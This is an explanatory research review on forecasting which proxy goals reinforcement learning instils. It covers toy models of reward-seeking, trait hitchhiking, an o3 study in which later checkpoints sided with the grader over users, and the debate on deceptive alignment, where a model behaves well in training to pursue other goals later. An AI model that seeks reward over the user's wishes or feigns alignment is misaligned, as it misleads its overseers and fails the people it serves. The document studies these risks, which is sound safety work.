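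Designers often train an agent on one task after another, so the order of learning is partly their choice. Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 such sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 new environments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They identify salient features as one influence on the agents' behaviour. This would fit the finding that image classifiers rely too much on features that are easy to extract.

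### A solvable model of reward-seeking

The corner is a useful proxy in only one environment. A language model trained on thousands of tasks could learn to reason about what the grader will score highly, a proxy that works in all of them. This is called reward-seeking, and *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post, offers a toy model of when it should emerge.

The post starts by splitting the model's expected reward in one environment into two parts:

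expected reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that the model uses reward-seeking reasoning in a given attempt, and r is its average reward when it does. The average reward when it doesn't is l, which the post calls local skill because it comes from habits that suit one environment. Training raises p when r is larger than l, as in the policy-gradient equation for two competing behaviours. But here r and l also improve during training, r at a speed proportional to how often the model uses reward-seeking reasoning and l at a speed proportional to how often it doesn't.

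In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local skill in two ways. It can get more reward from the start, provided that local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or it can start with equal reward and improve fast enough to pull ahead. Both are difficult because p begins very small, so local skill gets nearly all the practice at first.

Adding environments can change the outcome because learning transfers between them. If reward-seeking reasoning transfers well and local skill hardly transfers, each new environment strengthens reward-seeking everywhere but improves local skill only in that environment. The post finds a critical diversity, the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number rises as the initial rate of reward-seeking falls, roughly linearly on a log-log plot.

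A simple version of the model can be solved exactly. Suppose there are N identical environments, reward-seeking already earns the full reward of 1 whenever the model tries it, and it transfers perfectly. Local skill doesn't transfer at all. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then gives

dp/dt = N p²(1 − p)²(1 − l)

dl/dt = (1 − p) l²(1 − l)²

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and shows that −1/p + ln(p/(1 − p)) always rises N times as much as −1/l + ln(l/(1 − l)).

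If local skill starts at 0.2, its expression has risen by about 10 when the skill reaches 0.99 and there is little left to gain. For p to rise from 0.1% to 50%, its own expression must rise by about 1,005, so the model needs about 101 environments. Other starting rates give:

| Initial rate of reward-seeking | Environments needed to reach 50% before local skill reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 |
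| 0.1% | about 101 |
| 0.01% | about 1,004 |

With a single environment and a starting rate of 1%, reward-seeking would rise only to 1.1% in the same period.

The timing is very different from the mouse's. With 200 environments and a starting rate of 0.1%, reward-seeking has reached only 0.2% by t = 3.4, while local skill has risen from 0.20 to 0.32. Reward-seeking passes 50% at about t = 8. With 101 environments, reaching 50% takes more than 100 units of time. A general proxy may therefore arrive late and suddenly, after the model has picked up many local habits, so checking only the first behaviours to appear would miss it.

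### What the toy model assumes

*Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as possibly unrealistic. The main ones are:

- Every attempt either uses reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't, and a single number describes the tendency in each environment.
- The model can eventually earn full reward either way.
- Each skill improves in proportion to how much the model practises it.
- Improving one skill has no effect on the other.
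- Transfer effects from different environments simply add up.
- The model trains on all the environments in parallel, for long enough that the outcome stops changing.

The result about diversity also requires that reward-seeking helps on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skill. The post checks this in simulations where environments differ in difficulty and similar environments share more of what the model learns. The same kind of scaling appeared with three ways of spreading out the environments.

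The assumption that the two skills are independent seems especially doubtful, because a model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to do the task. According to the post, reward-seeking would win more easily if reward-seeking attempts also benefited from local skill. One reader objected that the post's model leaves out how hard it is to learn a skill. If reward-seeking relied mostly on local skill, improving that skill directly might be easier.

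Another discussion under the post raised the more basic limitation that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, yet it isn't reward-seeking. Nothing in the equations is specific to reward, so p could equally stand for the habit of reading instructions carefully, and varied training would favour that habit for the same reasons. To forecast which general habit training will favour most, researchers would need to know how common each one is at the start, how much reward it adds and how well it transfers.

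The post proposes measuring these quantities in small language models built for the purpose. Researchers would first fine-tune a model until reward-seeking reasoning was common enough to study, then train it on single environments and on larger sets. If the theory is right, a more diverse set should need less of this initial fine-tuning.

### Starting points

Because the starting rate matters so much, some researchers study the model as it enters reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines what a model carries over from pretraining and from early fine-tuning on example answers. It illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training mostly strengthens patterns that were already common.

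The cleaning robot with three fixed policies behaved this way. The rug policy started with a lead of 10% to 5%, and equal rewards widened it. If demonstrations had first raised the dirt policy to 15%, training would have widened the dirt policy's lead instead. Geodesic similarly argues that reward doesn't determine what kind of reasoning produces a language model's rewarded behaviour.

This kind of forecast would be based on tests of the model before reinforcement learning, rather than on statistics of the training data. Rare patterns could be hard to find this way, since testers would need tens of thousands of attempts to find a pattern that occurs in one attempt in 10,000. In the toy model, such a pattern can still become dominant if training is diverse enough.

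### Traits that come along with reward

Training can also spread a trait that isn't rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average value changes between generations. They compare it to the foxes that a Soviet geneticist bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

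In the version for language models, the population consists of all the answers a model might give, weighted by their probability. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the way of scoring the trait stays the same, then

change in average trait = covariance of ω and s

Suppose the trait is agreeing with a hint from the user. Before the training step, 30% of answers are correct and agree with the hint, 20% are correct and disagree, 10% are wrong and agree, and 40% are wrong and disagree. The step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong answer by 0.9. Agreement then rises from 40% to 33% + 9% = 42%. The grader checked only for correctness, but agreement rose because it was more common among correct answers than wrong ones.

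If the score can also change, the equation has a second term, which is the average change in score weighted by the answers' new probabilities. This term matters for traits defined by a model's internal activity, because a training step may change how the network represents the same answer.

### Following hints in an arithmetic test

Soubki and colleagues first checked the idea in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could calculate every probability exactly. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. During training, traits found more often in high-quality answers became more common, and traits found more often in low-quality answers became rarer.

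They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right between runs. To measure how much the model relied on the suggestions, they asked it 512 questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and recorded how often it switched its answer to match.

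| Share of training hints that were right | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | Close to zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every one |

With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so the models that came to rely on hints were the ones whose training hints beat chance. A designer could have calculated before training which hints would do so. Models came to rely on hints even in the 50% condition, where always following them earns the reward half the time and doing the arithmetic could earn it every time. Each run had only 100 updates, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have corrected this. The switch to relying on hints occurs somewhere between 25% and 50% hint accuracy, but the experiment doesn't locate it more precisely.

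In each condition, the sum of the covariances from every step was within 0.033 of the measured change. A second experiment tracked features inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. The researchers extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many separate signals. They selected 15 features, some correlated with reward before training and some not.

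Features generally grew stronger if their initial correlation was positive and weakened if it was negative. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's training accuracy kept improving. The covariance again matched the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers froze all the layers up to the one they measured to keep the scoring fixed, but they say this may be impractical in realistic training.

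### Accounting is not yet forecasting

The Price equation is exact, but ω depends on the probabilities after the training step. Researchers can therefore use the equation to explain a change only after it has happened, and Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting rather than forecasting. The initial correlations come closer to a forecast, but they predicted only the usual direction of change. The size and timing varied between features.

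A full forecast would need another equation for how the probabilities change. The toy model of reward-seeking provides one by assuming how skills grow and transfer. Its forecasts are therefore definite, but their accuracy depends on those assumptions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common and measure how strong each one is. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework also supports the toy model's main hypothesis, because it predicts that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

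A successful test of the decomposition shows that it accounts for how traits changed in those runs. To test the prediction about diversity, researchers need a separate experiment that varies the number of environments while keeping compute and the starting model the same.

### Later versions of o3 sided with the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure in a trained language model because pleasing the grader and helping the user usually require the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated the two by teaching the model to believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then observed whose wishes it followed.

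They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Better memory for the taught beliefs wouldn't explain this on its own, since each version had learned what both sides wanted. The result is consistent with a proxy goal that strengthens late in training, but it comes from a single run, and the trend alone can't show which feature of the training caused it.

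An attempt in December 2026 to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an openly released language model, failed. The toy model would allow for this difference if Olmo 3's training was less varied or if reward-seeking was rarer at the start of training. But Olmo 3 differs from the model that showed the effect in many other ways, and the toy model can't explain the result without measurements from both of the starting rate of reward-seeking, its advantage in reward and its transfer between environments.

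## Could learning order forecast a proxy goal?

The mouse headed for the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, and o3 sided more with its grader late in training, but nobody had calculated either result from the training data in advance. An argument that researchers could make such forecasts needs four premises:

1. The proxy and the intended goal each correspond to a feature whose statistics researchers can measure before training.
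2. Those statistics determine which feature the network learns first.
3. What the network learns first shapes what it relies on after training.
4. What the network relies on to predict or act is what it will pursue in new situations.

The evidence from solvable models mostly concerns the middle two premises. The first and last seem much weaker.

### Measuring a goal before training

Once someone has chosen the two features, designers can easily measure how often a hint or a rug appears, how strongly it correlates with reward, and how often it conflicts with the intended goal.

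For a realistic training set, nobody has a list of candidate goals to measure. Some candidates also have identical statistics. A cleaning robot might learn to remove dirt, or to keep dirt out of its camera's view. If it never covers its camera during training, both goals depend on the same pixels and earn the same reward, so no measurement of the images or rewards can distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, the statistics also change with the agent's behaviour.

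Even an incomplete list would be useful, because designers could check the proxies they suspect. They could also sample the agent's behaviour before training. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, its rate is probably below 0.3%. In the policy-gradient equation for one behaviour and one alternative, a behaviour that starts at 0.3% takes about 344 units of time to reach 50%, even with a reward advantage of 1. In the extreme case, a trait that no possible answer displays can't become more or less common, as Soubki and colleagues point out. The delay for rare behaviours is only a rough guide, since more diverse training could shorten it.

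### From statistics to order

Theorems about deep linear networks and a successful test in word2vec support the second premise. The learning order also depends on the optimizer and the starting weights, but designers know these before training and can include them in the calculation.

They can't predict the effects of random sampling in the same way. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times from the same starting weights, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. The runs ended very differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward probably amplifies small differences.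 Still, a forecast for a system like this could only give probabilities.

A more basic problem is that a language model has usually learned the concepts of both the proxy and the intended goal during pretraining, before it receives any reward. A forecast would therefore have to predict which of these concepts the model will come to use during further training.

Suppose a pretrained model already represents rugs and dirt as separate internal features, with typical sizes of 3 and 1. We then train only a linear output on top, starting from zero, on labels that both features predict perfectly. The two weights grow together in the ratio 3:1, so the model learns neither feature first, yet the rug feature supplies 90% of the output. The forecast therefore depends on how strongly the model already represents each concept, which we can't determine from the pixels or words in the new dataset.

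Researchers could measure this in the pretrained model itself. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training. If so, researchers could compute the model's neural tangent kernel before fine-tuning and use the formulas for lazy training. Long reinforcement learning runs may change the model's features too much for this to work.

### Does the first feature last?

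*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, an early feature can "screen off" a later one by filling the same role, which leaves little pressure to learn an alternative. Training with low path dependence reaches much the same result whichever feature the model learns first.

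They treat path dependence as a cluster of properties that they suspect, but have not proved, go together. Two of these are how much repeated runs differ and how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. The four-premise argument needs an awkward combination of the two, because runs must be similar enough for data statistics to determine the learning order, but early features must also persist or the order won't matter.

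Hebbar and Hubinger ask what we could predict about an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy in half of its training runs. If each run settles on its proxy early, developers could pause training and check which proxy the run will end with. A forecast from the data alone would be no better than a coin flip, because all the runs share the same data. If every run ended with the same goal whatever it learned first, the data might predict that goal, but knowing the learning order wouldn't improve the prediction.

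In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) accepts that training could meet both conditions needed for a forecast, with similar runs reaching similar results and early behaviour predicting late behaviour. The evidence Hubinger collects is mixed. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently, and repeated reinforcement learning runs often succeed or fail by chance. However, networks that grok reach the exact solution despite a long period of memorizing, and other work found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data.

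*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, makes a more direct comparison between networks that learned the same tasks by grokking and by steady improvement. The three tasks were handwritten digits, modular addition and a physics classification problem. The networks learned the same features either way but encoded them differently. None of the tasks involved an agent, so the result doesn't show whether an agent's goals would also be the same by either route.

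The results on shortcuts suggest that a shortcut's persistence is partly predictable, because it depends on how often the training data contradict the shortcut. They also suggest a weaker version of the third premise, in which a strong feature may be learned first and also dominate at the end, without the early learning causing the later dominance. Learning order could then still warn designers about a proxy, but delaying the proxy early in training might not help, because the network would still come to rely on such a strong feature later.

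### When a feature becomes a goal

A classifier that relies on the background of a photograph doesn't have backgrounds as a goal. Even in an agent, a feature can trigger a habit without becoming something the agent tries to reach. In its first phase, the mouse moved up or left regardless of where the cheese was. Similarly, a robot might turn towards bright patches and stop at the first chair in its way. If its goal were to reach rugs, it would go round the chair.

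Finding a feature that affects an agent's actions isn't enough to identify the agent's goal. Hubinger mentions interpretability work that found a coin detector connected to the actions of an agent playing CoinRun. But agents trained on the same game ran past coins that researchers had moved.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by forecasting behaviour in specified situations. "The robot will choose a clean rug over dirt on a bare floor" is a useful warning whether or not we say the robot has a goal. But this weaker claim doesn't cover what a more capable agent would do with options it never had in training, which is what many safety arguments are about.

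The fourth premise is especially hard to check when the proxy and the intended goal agree throughout training. Even then, the learning process sometimes consistently favours one of them. In Hubinger's example, a classifier is trained on shapes whose colour also identifies the class. When the colours are swapped, it classifies by colour. In a case like this, how easily each feature is learned, and perhaps the order in which they are learned, could predict which feature the network will use.

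In other cases there may be no difference in behavior to measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a model that wants high reward for the whole episode with one that wants each action to receive as much credit as possible. If the only reward comes at the end, as is standard for language models, the two behave identically. According to Redwood Research, "implicit priors" determine which of several equally successful motivations emerges. Examples include simplicity and whether the motivation requires reasoning that training never uses. Solvable models don't yet quantify these priors. If the two motivations also developed at the same time, learning order couldn't distinguish them either.

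### Order in the debate about deceptive alignment

Alignment researchers have used learning order in their arguments without being able to calculate it. The most detailed debate is about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later.

Hubinger's argument for high path dependence starts with a model that has learned rough proxies, such as going right in CoinRun. Further training can improve either these proxies or the model's understanding of the world. Going right already earns most of the reward, so refining that proxy brings little benefit. Hubinger therefore expects a model trained on a complex task to understand its training process before its proxies are perfect.

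At that point, training could replace the proxies with a reference to what the designers want. It could also turn the proxies into long-term goals, which would give the model a reason to cooperate until training ends. Hubinger considers the second change easier, because the model can then use everything it knows about the designers' wishes without adopting them. Training would then also stop changing the proxies, since the model would perform equally well whatever its long-term goals were.

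Hubinger also expects deception under low path dependence, where learning order plays no role. A deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, so its goal can be simple to specify. But deception requires extra reasoning, which makes the model slower and so a less likely result of training. In the discussion under the talk, Hubinger put the chance of eventual deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments. Hubinger asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

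Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the dangerous orders are unlikely. A deceptive model must pursue goals, care about the long term, understand the intended goal and know that it is in training. If it understands the intended goal before it coherently pursues anything, training can direct it to that goal, and nothing in training pushes it toward a separate proxy. If it does learn a proxy first, examples in which the proxy fails can still correct it until the model becomes deceptive. Wheaton considers long-term goals and awareness of training very unlikely to appear in pretraining.

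Robert Kirk raised a related objection in a comment on Hubinger's talk, arguing that a model's goals probably use the same internal concepts as its knowledge of the world. If the model's goal were built from its concept of the intended goal, the goal would improve as the concept did. The model might then never understand the intended goal while pursuing a different one, which is the situation that makes deception useful.

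These replies seem strongest for language models, which learn many human concepts from text before they receive any reward. But having a concept of the intended goal doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to pursue that goal. In the arithmetic experiment, models learned to follow hints even though they had presumably read plenty about correct answers.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, proposes that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. These become heuristics, or "shards", that are active in particular contexts and influence what the agent experiences next. A robot that learns early to head for rugs may then rarely visit the bare floors where it could learn to look for dirt.

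| Argument | What comes early | Premises it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbar and Hubinger on high path dependence | Any feature that fills a role before its rivals | Early features last |
| Hubinger on deceptive alignment | Understanding of training, before perfect proxies | Training has a predictable order, and early proxies last |
| Wheaton's reply | Understanding of the intended goal, before coherent goal pursuit | Training has a predictable order, and the model comes to pursue the goal it understands |
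| Shard theory | Simple heuristics that earned reward | Early features last and go on to guide behaviour |

None of these arguments includes the measurements that the first premise requires. Hubinger and Wheaton can disagree about which property comes first partly because nobody has a singular value, or any equivalent number, for the property "knows that it is in training".

### A mechanics of learning

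Simon and colleagues expect a general theory of training to emerge, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it with physics, where the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing each molecule. They want the theory to make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, help people design datasets, and provide foundations for AI safety work.

They claim less about goals. They treat learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and interpretability research as its biology. Goals belong to its psychology, which they describe as the level farthest from their own. A successful learning mechanics might therefore establish how statistics determine order, but interpretability research would have to connect the learned features to goals. Their list of open problems also includes a theory of natural data and a formal definition of a feature, and the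 first premise needs both. They expect learning mechanics can solve the problems on this list within a decade.

In *Physics of RL*, Alexander Meinke says this kind of science can work in alignment only if most small details of training have little effect on the outcome and a handful of large-scale quantities control it. His candidates are the quantities in the toy model of reward-seeking. Different language models learn skills in a similar order, which gives some reason to hope that this condition holds. But small random differences did affect the outcome in Zhong's 60 runs, which is a reason for caution. Apollo Research hopes that measuring training pressures will help settle disputes that currently rest on qualitative arguments.

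### A fair test

A small experiment with the cleaning robot could test much of the four-premise argument. The two candidate goals are reaching rugs and reaching dirt. In most training flats the dirt lies on a rug, so a robot pursuing either goal earns a reward of 1. In a fraction c of flats, the dirt lies on bare floor and the rug is clean, so only a robot that goes to the dirt earns the reward.

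Researchers would first train the robot on demonstrations until it chose dirt over rugs at a known rate p₀. They would measure this rate in separate flats where the robot gets no reward and learns nothing. If it behaves like an agent choosing between two fixed policies, the earlier policy-gradient formula for one behaviour and one alternative applies, with c as the reward advantage of going to the dirt. For twelve conditions, it forecasts that the robot will choose dirt half the time at these times:

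| Starting rate of choosing dirt | c = 10% | c = 3% | c = 1% | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 55 | 164 | never |
| 20% | 65 | 217 | 652 | never |
| 5% | 248 | 828 | 2,484 | never |

The researchers would fit one time scale to pilot runs in a condition outside the table, then publish the table before training. If training stops at t = 300, they would forecast that the robot will mostly choose dirt in six conditions and rugs in the other six. Always predicting the initially more common behaviour would match only half of these forecasts.

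A slightly better simple rule is that any conflict leads the robot to dirt. It agrees with the formula in nine of the twelve conditions, so the three where they disagree should get the most training runs. The switching times would be another check. At the same c, a robot starting at 5% should take about 3.8 times as long to switch as one starting at 20%. Under natural policy gradient the ratio would be 2.1, so the experiment must fix the update rule in advance.

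Researchers could test whether early learning has a lasting effect by training two groups of robots to the same 20% starting rate. One group would see the rug demonstrations first and the other the dirt demonstrations first, and then both would see a mixture that brought them to 20%. The formula contains only the current rate, so it predicts the same switching time for both groups. If the robots that learned about rugs first took longer to switch, their early learning would have had a lasting effect that didn't show in their behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning.

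The final test would place the robot in new flats, at equal distances from a clean rug and a dirty patch of bare floor. Furniture would block the direct routes, and the rugs and floors would have unfamiliar colours. Finding a way round the furniture to the clean rug would be stronger evidence of a proxy goal than driving towards the rug and getting stuck.

This design starts with both behaviours already present, as in a pretrained model. A second version could start with an untrained network, vary how visible the rugs are, and use the network's kernel to forecast which feature it will learn first. For a language model, the two behaviours could be following a hint and working out the answer. Olmo 3 would be a practical choice because its developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used these checkpoints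 for the failed replication of the o3 result. Researchers would use deliberately wrong hints to measure how often the model shows each behaviour at the start, then publish their forecast before giving the model any reward.
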